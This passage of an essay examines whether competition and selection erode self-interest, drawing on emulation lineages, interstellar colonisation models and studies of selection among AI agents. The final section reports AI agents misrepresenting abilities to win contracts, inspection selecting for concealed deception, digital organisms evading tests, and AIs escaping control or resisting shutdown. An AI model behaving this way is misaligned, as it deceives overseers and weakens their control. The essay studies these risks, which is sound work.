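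Writers also disagree about whose aims the copies would serve. A critic replying to Hanson for Econlib (2016) argues that most people would not regard ems as human, and neither would the law. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in, so most ems would effectively be slaves with little personality. Such workers might accept deletion as readily as the copies Shulman describes, but out of obedience to an owner. Self-interest would then survive in the owners, who could select for docile ems as farmers select for docile cattle.

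### Would a copy die for its twin?

One objection is that a copy of an egoist is another egoist. Identical twins also have a relatedness of 1, yet most would not give up their lives because their twin was slightly better at a job. In the thought experiment *Help Me Imagine*, Hanson asks how people would feel about a hundred exact copies of their whole community. Some might want close contact with the copies, and others might want none.

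Shulman answers that people already hold a variety of views about what matters in survival. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity matters, such as a continuing chain of memories and intentions, and that identity itself does not. On a view that emphasises psychological similarity, deleting an emulation and starting a copy from the night before may be no worse than forgetting an evening's drinking. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies. Shulman acknowledges that the question concerned a person's successors, not copies who exist side by side.

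An emulation may also accept death for a cause without believing it will survive. A soldier who would die for her country once might do so a hundred million times if other copies of her could carry on her projects.

The answer is stronger because a lineage needs only a few willing originals. If only one person in a million would make a suitable superorganism, today's population of eight billion contains about 8,000 of them. A single copy that doubled every week could have a billion descendants in 30 weeks, given enough hardware. Survey answers are weak evidence of what people would do when facing deletion, but a lineage could stage convincing deletions and see who cooperated.

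Shulman also gives egoists a reason to change their descendants. Suppose an emulation cares about its own future copies but not about other copies of the same ancestor. Before it splits in two, it cares equally about both future copies. It would do best to make each copy care about the other as much as about itself, since otherwise they may waste resources fighting. Concern for one's own future could therefore lead to copies who no longer put themselves first.

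### Divergence and shared flaws

Copies are identical only at the start. A copy's values may change if it makes friends outside the lineage or comes to resent its work. Shulman's solution is to run each copy for a limited time and then replace it with another from the same saved state. This limits how far the copies in a lineage diverge, as the single-cell stage does for the cells in a body. Suppose one copy in 10,000 becomes disloyal during a day's work. If every copy restarts from the original state each morning, the disloyal share never exceeds 0.01%. If each copy instead continues from the previous day's state, about 31% will have become disloyal after ten years, even if disloyal copies multiply no faster than loyal ones.

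Restarting a copy from a saved state erases what it learned that day, so the method suits short tasks better than careers. A lineage can save new states after training, but it then has to test each one for changes in loyalty. One disloyal copy that escaped and found its own hardware could multiply outside the lineage's control, like a transmissible cancer.

Testing offers much less reassurance about flaws that every copy shares. Suppose ten guards must all approve before a vault opens, and a trick works on one person in ten. The trick would fool all ten guards one time in ten billion if they were unrelated people who responded independently, but one time in ten if they were copies of one person in the same state. The only safeguard Shulman offers is testing a saved state before using it widely, but this finds only the weaknesses that testers think to look for. A lineage could reduce the danger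 by employing outsiders or keeping several different versions of itself, but it would lose some of the mutual trust that made it strong.

### Selfishness between lineages

Individual self-interest disappears within a successful superorganism, because a copy that accepts deletion for its lineage's aims treats its own survival as a means to those aims. Someone who thinks of all her copies as herself might still call the choice selfish, because she expects to live on in the others, but she too is protecting the lineage.

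This process doesn't make the lineage care about outsiders. If two lineages have a relatedness of 0, Hamilton's rule never favours a sacrifice by one for the other. If they meet once in a Prisoner's Dilemma, each still gains by defecting, and may have billions of loyal copies to help it do so.

Shulman's example of war shows how the merger could make conflict more dangerous. One power consists of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. For a self-concerned individual, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could regard the same losses as no worse than its routine deletions, because it can restore its members as it builds new hardware with captured resources. The tenfold growth it needs to recover takes about ten weeks if it doubles every three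 weeks. Its enemies could deter it only by threatening something it values more than its running copies, such as its saved states.

Repeated dealings, reputation and enforcement could still support cooperation among such lineages. The lineages could also use their trusted copies to police agreements with one another, which Shulman considers a possible route to global order. Without such an order, a society of self-interested agents might continue with a few enormous lineages as its members. In such a small population, extortion can flourish, and a lineage may gain by harming its rivals even at some loss to itself.

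## Open-ended expansion and whether self-interest survives it

Lineages that treat their members as expendable have an advantage over people who look after themselves, and any agent that cares only about growth may have the same advantage. A self-interested agent eventually uses some resources for its own benefit, such as comfort or amusement, and it cannot invest those resources in more copies of itself, machines or territory. Competition therefore threatens self-interest as well as altruism.

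Suppose two agents start equally rich, and each can earn 3.0% a year, compounded continuously. One reinvests everything. The other spends a tenth of its income on its own enjoyment, so its wealth grows at 2.7%. After *t* years,

reinvestor's wealth ÷ spender's wealth = exp(0.003 × *t*).

The ratio is about 20 after 1,000 years and about 10¹³ after 10,000. After the first 1,000 years, the spender has about 500 billion times what it started with but owns less than 5% of the total.

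The spender could be very patient and still spend 0.3% of its wealth each year. In a standard economic model of saving, an agent whose satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its consumption spends a fixed fraction of its wealth each year, equal to its rate of impatience. A rate of 0.3% means the agent values a pleasure next year only 0.3% less than the same pleasure now, and few people are that patient.

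Neither agent could keep growing at these rates for 10,000 years. At 2.7%, the spender alone would multiply its wealth by about 10¹¹⁷, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Bostrom points out that even colonisation at the speed of light in every direction would add resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed. Exponential growth must eventually give way to a race for territory, where a small difference in speed could matter as much as a small difference in growth rates does in this example.

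### Bostrom's two scenarios

Bostrom describes two ways competition among emulations might eliminate what people value. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", engineers learn to separate the parts of a mind and connect them to parts of other minds. An emulation can then hire specialised modules to do its arithmetic, then to talk for it, and eventually to make decisions about its life. Emulations that prefer to do these things themselves gradually lose out to more efficient competitors. The economy could end up full of structures far more intelligent than any human, but without any conscious beings to benefit from them.

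In "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds may stay conscious, but they no longer play, joke, make art or spend time with friends, because the fittest way of life is endless repetitive work.

Self-interest disappears from the first world if only conscious beings can benefit from anything. The second world still contains beings with their own welfare, but they devote no resources to it.

Bostrom calls agents that keep their consciousness and hobbies "eudaemonic" and contrasts them with agents that maximise fitness. This distinction differs from the one between kind and selfish agents. An egoist who lives for good food and conversation is eudaemonic, and an emulation that works itself to exhaustion for the sake of its copies is a fitness-maximiser.

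People who value large families already show how a preference can raise fitness. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes birth control and regards high fertility as a blessing. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. He also cites research in which university-educated women had 35% lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling. These differences do not show that pleasure in general lowers fitness.

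Enjoyable activities might survive because they advertise useful qualities. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can bear, and a witty or musical mind might likewise prove its quality by wasting effort. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of what we enjoy. Emulations can reproduce without attracting a mate, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly, as a lender today checks a borrower's bank statements rather than his watch. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in which rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of their own wealth.

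He sees no strong reason to think that evolution will lead to either scenario by default, and none to think that it won't. The first might not happen, for example, if modules had to fit one another so closely that something like a human mind remained the most efficient unit. He aims to weaken the assumption that evolution, having produced minds like ours, will keep producing things we value.

### Who leads a colonisation race

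*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) works out what a race for territory would select for. Hanson wanted to know whether alien colonists could have passed through our region of space and left it looking empty, but the model applies equally well to our descendants.

In the model, a "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with usable matter around it. It grows into a colony and launches more seeds, many of which fail on the way. The first seed to reach an oasis gets it, because nobody can enforce property rights over places no one has reached. Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that colonists' values vary, and that colonies are free to act on those values.

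The speed at which a lineage advances is

distance per jump ÷ (years spent growing + years spent travelling).

To keep its lineage at the frontier, each colony must launch enough seeds for at least one to succeed on average. If frontier colonies could average more than one success, some could trade the surplus for extra speed, and their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. At a stable frontier, therefore, exactly one seed per colony succeeds on average, however many it launches.

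To put invented figures on this, suppose a colony can launch 1,024 seeds after growing for 100 years. Half of them fail in every 10 light-years, and they travel at half the speed of light. After 100 light-years one seed is left, so the lineage advances 100 light-years every 300 years. If each colony spends part of its resources on enjoyment, it launches fewer seeds, and the lineage has to make shorter jumps:

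| Share spent on enjoyment | Seeds launched | Light-years per jump | Years per jump | Light-years behind after a million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,024 | 100.0 | 300.0 | – |
| 1% | 1,014 | 99.9 | 299.7 | 160 |
| 10% | 922 | 98.5 | 297.0 | 1,700 |
| 50% | 512 | 90.0 | 280.0 | 12,000 |

Devoting half of its resources to enjoyment slows a lineage by less than 4%, because losing half of the seeds shortens a jump by only 10 light-years. But the fastest lineages hold the frontier, so even a lineage that devotes 1% to enjoyment will eventually lose its place there.

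Hanson's frontier colonists would spend heavily on helping their seeds arrive. If only one in a trillion ordinary seeds would succeed, halving the failure rate per light-year would raise the odds to one in a million. A colony could then justify spending up to a million times as much on each seed.

A self-interested agent might not want to travel. In the example, 1,023 out of 1,024 seeds are lost, so an agent that valued its own survival would board one only if it were desperate. Copies that do not mind dying, like the members of Shulman's superorganisms, would make much better colonists. The agent could also stay at home and send machines without minds, but it might then gain little from the distant territory.

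*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) describes life at the frontier as hard and without luxuries. Colonies grow as fast as they can and neglect what happens to the oasis after the seeds have left. Hanson adds that the colonists may still find value and happiness in their lives. The model allows this because selection acts against using resources for pleasure, and a colonist who enjoyed building seeds would not use any extra resources.

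### What remains behind the frontier

Most of the colonised volume will eventually lie far behind the frontier, so what happens there matters more for the survival of self-interested agents than what happens at the frontier. In 1998 Hanson expected this region to be nearly empty. He argued that colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' preferences and do all they can to catch up. They leave any oasis that supports only slow growth, and those who remain after the seeds have gone want to follow as soon as possible. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing.

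In the 2008 version, Hanson reaches a much more favorable conclusion. He points out that a lineage can stay competitive for a long time even if it occasionally leaves a few settlers behind, because the race selects only weakly against such diversions. A few settlers are enough to fill the region. If one oasis in a million has settlers, and the number of settled oases doubles every 1,000 years, settlers will occupy nearly all the oases in about 20,000 years.

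It is hard to predict what these settlers would want, because the race has put so little selection pressure on their preferences. They might include self-interested people who live very comfortably. But they descend from whoever was at the frontier when it passed, so they would not be descendants of a society that stayed at home. Hanson also leaves open what later, local competition among the settlers would select for.

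He claims little certainty for any of this, estimating at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years.

### Locust-like values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up the same worry in a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* He counts pleasure and leisure as part of goodness, along with beauty and concern for the weak. Egoists also value pleasure and leisure, so much of his argument applies to them.

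Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. In the first, competition makes everyone worse off by their own standards, as when rivals burn resources to colonise faster although all of them would prefer to go slower. They have a common interest in stopping, and could do so if they can make binding agreements. In the second, some agents may have values that Carlsmith calls "locust-like": they want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and have no further use for them. On reaching a galaxy, a locust might burn all of it to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody can bargain with it for a slower race, because it would gain nothing it wants.

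Besides locusts, Carlsmith considers rivals that have an advantage because they are willing to lie and steal, don't mind if their strategy causes suffering, or don't stop to ask whether they are making a mistake. An unscrupulous egoist could be just as willing to lie and steal, and just as indifferent to suffering. But he would still need to keep himself alive, and Carlsmith counts the need to protect something frail as a competitive weakness.

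Members of the audience questioned how serious the problem is. One suggested that people could allow every kind of value except the locusts'. Carlsmith agreed that locusts were probably the most worrying case, but thought the other ways of gaining an advantage would still need attention. Another said that competition can reward goodness, since firms succeed by giving people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve those who can pay, and that the agents who have money in the far future may not want anything good.

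A third questioner wondered whether bad agents would have the advantage on average. Carlsmith admitted that his argument was "a little cheat-sy", because he could choose whichever rival would do best against good values. He saw this as a reason for hope, since that rival might never appear. He also doubted that agents can be ranked on a single scale of competitiveness. A shark beats a gorilla in water but loses on land, and locusts might also do well only in some environments.

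Locusts might also be conscious. They would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, and Carlsmith thinks it an open question whether being able to model itself and the world is enough to make a mind conscious. He is more doubtful that they would feel pleasure. Even if they were conscious and felt pleasure, they would pursue their own spread and treat their welfare at best as a means to it, so they would be self-interested only in the third sense distinguished at the start.

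### Expand now, enjoy later

The main counter-argument is that an agent doesn't need to value expansion to expand. A far-sighted agent with any aim can copy the winning strategy for as long as the competition lasts, then spend what it has gained on that aim. In the growth example, someone who reinvested everything for 1,000 years would then have 20 times as much to spend as someone who had been spending all along. Competition would then not favor any particular values, because agents with completely different aims would behave alike until it ended.

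Carlsmith discusses this as the strategy-stealing assumption, a term he takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and an agent that wants as much happiness as possible can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they finally make with them.

A long-term aim need not slow an agent's expansion. An interstellar seed would already have to carry vast stores of information about navigation and manufacturing, and an instruction to stop expanding at some point and start enjoying the results could add very little to that. The agent might also be able to send the details later, since messages can travel at the speed of light, faster than any seed.

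The patient agent could also start using resources for its own ends before expansion reaches the last galaxy. Once a colony has fallen too far behind to help the frontier, it can do this without affecting the race. A locust would instead keep burning that colony's resources for a tiny chance of catching up.

This argument is strong for agents that don't mind where or when their aims are achieved. Someone who wants happy lives to exist can be content with lives in a distant galaxy. An ordinary egoist wants to enjoy things himself, so he gains only from what he or his copies can reach. Even then, he would give up his own pleasure for theirs only if he regarded the copies as himself or cared about them for some other reason.

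### Why the enjoyment may never come

A patient agent's aims may drift before it can act on them. During the race it behaves exactly like a locust, so selection neither removes nor preserves its aim of eventually stopping to enjoy itself. Suppose one jump in 1,000 produces a colony that has lost this aim, and no colony ever regains it. At 100 light-years per jump, crossing the Milky Way takes about 1,000 jumps, after which 37% of lineages still have the aim. If the loss happens once in a million jumps, 99.9% still have it.

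Error-correcting codes could make accidental loss rarer than this. What an agent learns from its own way of life is harder to guard against. Someone who saves throughout their career may find it hard to spend anything in retirement, because they have come to value saving itself. Carlsmith expects a similar pressure on any agent that benefits from treating growth as an end in itself, and a million years of expansion would give that pressure a long time to act.

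Another danger is that successors will not share the agent's aims. A careful agent has to test each new design for a colony or mind before relying on it, while an agent content with any powerful successor can use the design at once. If testing takes 1% of each colony's resources, the careful lineage loses the same 160 light-years per million years as a lineage that spends 1% on pleasure. But some of the careless agent's untested successors may prefer comfort to expansion, so some testing benefits every agent. The careful lineage is handicapped only by the additional testing needed to preserve a taste for enjoyment.

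The pace of invention affects which danger matters more. A comment on *Moloch and the Pareto optimal frontier* suggests that competitiveness and human values can both improve while technology is advancing, and that people have to choose between them only when it stops advancing. By contrast, the risk from untested successors is probably greatest while designs are changing quickly, and should decline once there is nothing left to improve.

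Finally, some aims cannot be postponed. A person who wants to watch her children grow up cannot put it off for a million years, and someone in pain wants relief now. For an impatient egoist who discounts pleasure by even 0.3% a year, a pleasure 10,000 years away counts for less than a ten-trillionth of the same pleasure today. He could understand that a more patient rival will own nearly everything and still prefer to spend now. Hanson makes the same point about slower colonists, who may not think winning is worth what they would have to give up.

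Bostrom notes that the threat of competition can suppress enjoyment before any rival arrives, because eudaemonic agents that foresee their defeat may cut back on what they value to avoid it. So the strategy that preserves an agent's aims can, while it lasts, look much like the scenario of all work and no fun.

### What would decide the outcome

Whether expansion ends matters most for patient agents. If growth never stops, an agent that does not discount the future can always gain by postponing its pleasures a little longer, so it may postpone them forever and behave exactly like a locust.

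A limit to the race also protects lineages with a small handicap. Suppose two lineages start 10 light-years apart. On the side away from its rival, the slower one has a lead of 10 light-years, and it loses that lead after travelling roughly

10 light-years ÷ its handicap in speed.

In the earlier example, a lineage that spends 1% on pleasure is about 0.05% slower, so its rival overtakes it after about 20,000 light-years, well within a galaxy about 100,000 light-years across. If its only handicap is an instruction that slows it by one part in a trillion, it keeps its lead for 10 trillion light-years. The race would end long before the faster lineage got ahead, because the expansion of the universe puts galaxies beyond a certain distance, measured in billions of light-years, permanently out of reach. Chance events such as collisions with dust would also matter far more than the difference in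 speed.

The winner of the race may then attack its neighbours, so it also matters whether property rights or defences hold. Hanson assumes that defence takes far fewer resources than attack, because an invader must carry everything across interstellar distances to take an oasis that has had time to prepare. Long-range weapons might still destroy an oasis that nobody could conquer. This would be little use to an invader who wanted the resources, but could be worthwhile for an agent that wanted its rivals to have less.

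A reader who replied to Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and concluded that leaving locusts unchecked might lose only about 20% of the future's value. The reader acknowledged that the most efficient large structures in space might be too slow to dodge an attack. In a separate reply, the reader raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If one small group could start it, owning most of a galaxy would be no protection. The reader guessed there was around a 40% chance that this is possible, based on conversations with people who know more about the physics. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about the outcome of wars in space.

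Others disagree about whether a colonised universe would be peaceful. In Nautilus, Torres argues from evolutionary biology and international relations theory that colonising space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of universal conflict is "largely flawed and unpersuasive", and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space. Nobody has observed such a conflict, so both sides reason from theory and from rivalries on Earth.

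Even a large defensive advantage may be temporary if one side keeps growing faster. Suppose that each unit spent on defence stops ten units of attack, and that the 3.0% agent and the 2.7% agent spend everything they have on a war. The slower-growing agent is safe until its rival is more than ten times as rich, which takes about 770 years. If each unit of defence stops a million units of attack, it is safe for about 4,600 years. Lasting safety would require either a defence that no amount of wealth could overcome or an end to the difference in growth.

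Bostrom suggests that eudaemonic agents might survive a general war by making the right allies. If advanced minds could permanently commit themselves to a coalition, the coalitions would have to compete for the support of uncommitted agents. An agent that valued enjoyment could demand guaranteed security in return for joining. This protects only agents that still have something to offer when the coalitions start competing, so a society that had already fallen far behind might find no coalition willing to accept it on those terms.

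It is still uncertain how much enjoyment would slow expansion. In the colonisation example, resources spent on pleasure produce no seeds, but some pleasures might help colonists work. Suppose contentment takes 1% of a colony's resources and makes the rest 2% more productive. The colony then launches about 1% more seeds than one where everybody is miserable, and selection at the frontier favours it. If spending a further 1% on enjoyment raises productivity by only half a per cent, a colony that does so falls behind one that stops at the first 1%. Agents at the frontier could therefore lead fairly pleasant lives, but only with pleasures that raise productivity enough to make up for the resources they use.

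## Whether selection makes artificial agents selfish

Emulations and interstellar colonists are hypothetical, but companies already copy, modify and discard artificial agents. There is therefore some evidence about what selection does to such agents, and researchers have begun to study the process in small experiments.

### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that the most influential AI systems of the future will probably be selfish, even if many developers try to prevent it. He begins with Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and claims that AI development will meet all of them:

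- Companies, armies and private users need AI for different purposes, so many different systems will exist at the same time.
- Developers make new systems by adapting old ones, or at least reuse their designs and training data, so each generation resembles the last.
- People adopt and copy some systems more than others.

Firms and armies select which AI agents to use, under pressure from their rivals. Suppose one company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a competitor instructs its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can and has extra options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. A company that has people check every decision also falls behind one that lets its agents act alone. Hendrycks expects this competition to spread deception, power-seeking and anything that makes a system hard to switch off.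 A firm will keep a program longer if the firm's daily work depends on it, whether or not the program has any desire to survive.

Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects. A selfish agent spreads its own information, such as its code or learned behaviour, often at the expense of others. An AI that takes over a job and leaves somebody unemployed often counts as selfish, even if it has no concept of humans. Hendrycks also often calls an AI selfish if it helps other AIs but not people, because helping similar systems spreads much the same information. This is close to the biologists' definition, so a world full of selfish AIs might contain no self-interested agents. The definition also makes his conclusion easier to reach than it sounds, since a power loom that put weavers out of work would nearly count as selfish. The worry has to come from the further claim that these systems will be capable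 agents that deceive people and resist control.

Hendrycks then considers whether the processes that made humans cooperate would protect them from AI. Reciprocity works only while people have something to offer in return. By Hamilton's rule, AIs might make sacrifices for near-copies of themselves, but they are not related to us. All-AI groups would outcompete mixed groups once humans contributed nothing. Each process could make AIs cooperate with one another and leave people out. He also doesn't want to rely on intelligent machines discovering morality, since this would protect us only if moral truths exist, they are good for humans, and the machines act on them.

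### The countermeasures

Hendrycks thinks people can resist this pressure, and he proposes several safeguards because he expects each to have flaws. Developers could train AIs to follow a simulated "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote. They could add an artificial conscience, a separate component that blocks unacceptable actions, and build tools that inspect a system's internal workings. A coalition of AIs and humans could restrain any AI that tried to dominate the rest, and governments could regulate development and agree to compete less. He also advises against giving AIs rights in the next several decades, because rights would limit people's control over which systems spread.

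Training and testing can fail as emissions tests did with Volkswagen, whose cars ran cleanly in the test but polluted on the road. A coalition of AIs is useless if one AI is stronger than all the others combined. More fundamentally, a conscience that rules out some profitable options makes an agent less likely to be copied. Most of these safeguards therefore need rules that bind competitors too, which is why Hendrycks ends by urging companies and nations to cooperate.

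### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets them too, but people often kill dogs that attack humans or stop them from breeding, so many breeds have become more obedient without becoming more aggressive. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that selection will occur, then infers its results from wild animals, which evolved without anyone choosing which of them bred.

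Boudry and Friederich take their framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree. He places evolving populations in an imaginary space with several dimensions, such as how accurately individuals copy themselves and how far success depends on their own characteristics instead of luck. Populations in one region of this space are paradigm cases of natural selection, while others meet the conditions only marginally. Boudry and Friederich put AI development a long way from the paradigm:

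| | Typical wild animals | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| **New variants** | Mostly small, undirected changes | Deliberate changes, including complete redesigns |
| **Inheritance** | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| **Selection** | Blind | By people who can foresee some of the results |

The mixed inheritance matters because a company can copy one useful feature of a rival's system and leave the rest, so a harmful trait need not spread along with a useful one. But Boudry and Friederich give most weight to who does the selecting. An animal population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction and goes feral if it escapes that control. People decided to build and release GPT-5, rather than GPT-4 producing it by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

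Boudry and Friederich point out that a domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the result depends on what the breeders want.

They also answer the objection that an intelligent AI could work out which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. They say an agent that hides its selfishness to survive must already be selfish, so its deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without provoking developers into selecting against it, and they say they know of no compelling reason to expect this.

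They point out that market pressure has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records. After the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed serious security failures at Pan Am, the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

Hendrycks replies to the comparison with breeding that developers under pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive, even if they might choose differently when free to, so he sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. He seems right about the pressure, but this does not establish which traits it favours. That depends on what buyers reward, whether developers can see which traits they are selecting for, and whether they keep control of copying.

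### Buyers who reward ruthlessness

The airline comparison works because passengers bear much of the risk of a crash and will pay to reduce it. An AI agent that negotiates, trades or campaigns for its owner, however, can do most of its harm to other people. If it gets a better price by deceiving the other party, its owner gains, much as the owner of a fighting dog gains from the dog's aggression. Liability laws could make the owner pay, but only for deceptions that somebody discovers.

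Buyers who want honest agents may not get them, because they often cannot check an agent's claims. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues in which AI agents rewrote their own instructions as they bid for contracts. The agents began misrepresenting their abilities, which won them more contracts. In a 2025 experiment by El and Zou, models trained to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting behaved more harmfully. In both experiments, individual systems changed through reflection or training, not through selection among agents. But if deception wins contracts, selection would presumably favor it too.

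Suppose deceptive agents earn 10% more than honest ones, and people copy agents in proportion to their earnings. Inspectors must then find and remove more than 1 in 11 deceptive agents each generation to stop them from spreading. If inspectors remove only 1 in 20, deceptive agents that start as 1% of the population become the majority after about 105 generations.

### Selection that developers do not notice

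An experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues shows how breeders can ruin a trait they didn't mean to change. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a large language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and follow instructions. The 20 agents in each population differed only in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question involving five-digit numbers.

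Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. Another did not fine mistakes but charged 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it. The model produced the new agent's instructions by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors. The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy.

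Accuracy averaged over ten runs rose from 37% to 94% in the market that fined mistakes. In the market that charged for text, it fell from 37% to 10%, and the average answer shrank from 309 tokens to 160. An agent that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth, whereas one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth. The surviving instructions included "You are a silent calculator". These models calculate better when they write out their working, so selection against long answers also lowered accuracy, although the market did not penalise accuracy itself.

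Pilgrim and colleagues also ran populations in which agents disappeared at random. Accuracy in these populations rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, the rise could have been chance, but it may mean that the model tends to write more careful instructions whenever it rewrites them. If so, selection in the second market overcame this opposing tendency.

A company that checked its agents' answers would have noticed the problem at once. The result therefore supports Boudry and Friederich when breeders measure what they care about, but counts against them when breeders measure an easier substitute. Pilgrim and colleagues chose traits that researchers already knew were linked. Developers who select for low cost or for pleasing users might not know which other traits change as a result.

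Inspection can select for concealment. Suppose inspectors remove half of the crude deceivers in each generation but only 1% of the subtle ones, and both kinds are otherwise equally successful. If one deceiver in 1,000 is subtle at the start, nearly half will be subtle after ten generations. No agent has to plan this shift or want to survive, which weakens the objection that explaining behavior by deception is circular.

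Something similar has happened to much simpler programs. Rainey (2023), an evolutionary biologist, recounts an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria with "digital organisms", short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Mutants soon evolved that paused in the test environment, passed, and returned to dominate the population. Ofria then varied the test environment at random so that mutants could not recognise it, and they evolved to hedge their bets.

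These programs were nothing like modern AI, but they evaded a test without understanding it, even though the person breeding them knew exactly which trait he wanted to remove.

### Systems that copy themselves

Ofria's programs could do this partly because they reproduced by themselves. Rainey mainly worries that people might build AI systems that copy themselves with variation, because natural selection would act on such systems directly and they could spread beyond human control. He accepts that there would be less to fear if people could arrange for only beneficial systems to survive, but he thinks, based on biology, that self-replicating systems are hard to steer and even harder to predict.

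Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs became feral, copying themselves without supervision and competing for computing time and money, selection could produce the dominance and resistance to control that he fears. They disagree with him mostly about how likely AIs are to escape supervision. They add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution instead of being shaped by blind selection. But lineages that plan carefully can still lose ground to a competitor that plans only for growth.

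In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction and set the criteria for success, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from the surroundings. According to Stuff, they accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. A statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says they want that control to be central, absolute and complete. It also notes that evolvable AI systems could pass on what they had learned and improve themselves by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Complete control is a stricter standard than cattle breeding requires, because a single escaped program that copies itself may be enough to start a population outside human control.

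Rainey also describes a way in which selection might tie AI to people. Suppose society required that a person's AI assistant be copied only to their children. An assistant that kept its owner from having children would then leave no copies. Over many generations, the person and assistant might become a single reproducing unit, as happened with the two microbes that gave rise to cells with a nucleus. This would align the assistant with its owner's reproduction, but not necessarily with the owner's happiness, and Rainey fears that humans would be the subordinate partner. The arrangement would fail if assistants could spread by download, because they would no longer depend on their owners having children.

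### Populations of language-model agents

Other experiments put language models into social dilemmas and let the successful strategies spread. An early one, by Vallinder and Hughes in 2024, used a repeated game in which agents could give up something to benefit another agent. In each of ten generations, the best-performing half survived and advised the newcomers, who then devised their own strategies. According to a summary by Pilgrim and colleagues, under the same selection rule cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out that the models' tendencies when writing new strategies, rather than selection, caused the changes.

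Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked three newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write strategies for three games of 20 rounds each. Half of the requests asked for a collective attitude, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. The model then turned each strategy into a program, which gave the researchers 9,216 programs to draw on.

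The games were a public goods game, a game in which half of the group must contribute to prevent a disaster, and a game in which players harvest a shared resource that can run out. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. In every generation, each user compared results with one other user and was more likely to copy that person's choice if it had earned more. After 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the populations looked like this:

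| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare ranges from 0% (the lowest total payoff the game allows) to 100% (the highest). Selfish attitudes dominated all three games in the large groups, and everyone did very poorly.

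The theory of public goods predicts much of this difference. With the multiplier of 2 that Willis and colleagues used, a player who contributes 1 unit gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units in a group of 64. They suggest that selection between groups also helped the small groups. If half of the users are collective, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective users, and such a group can do very well. A random group of 64 will almost never be entirely collective.

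The models also responded differently to the same instruction. In the public goods game, groups consisting only of Gemini's selfish strategies still achieved good welfare, because those strategies often cooperated until near the end. GPT's selfish strategies almost always defected against one another, which produced nearly the worst possible result. Yet in groups of 64, selfish GPT users made up 65% of the final population in this game and 80% in the disaster game. Imitation spread the model that did best for its user, even when this left everyone worse off. Buyers choosing models in this way is a concern for the domestication reply.

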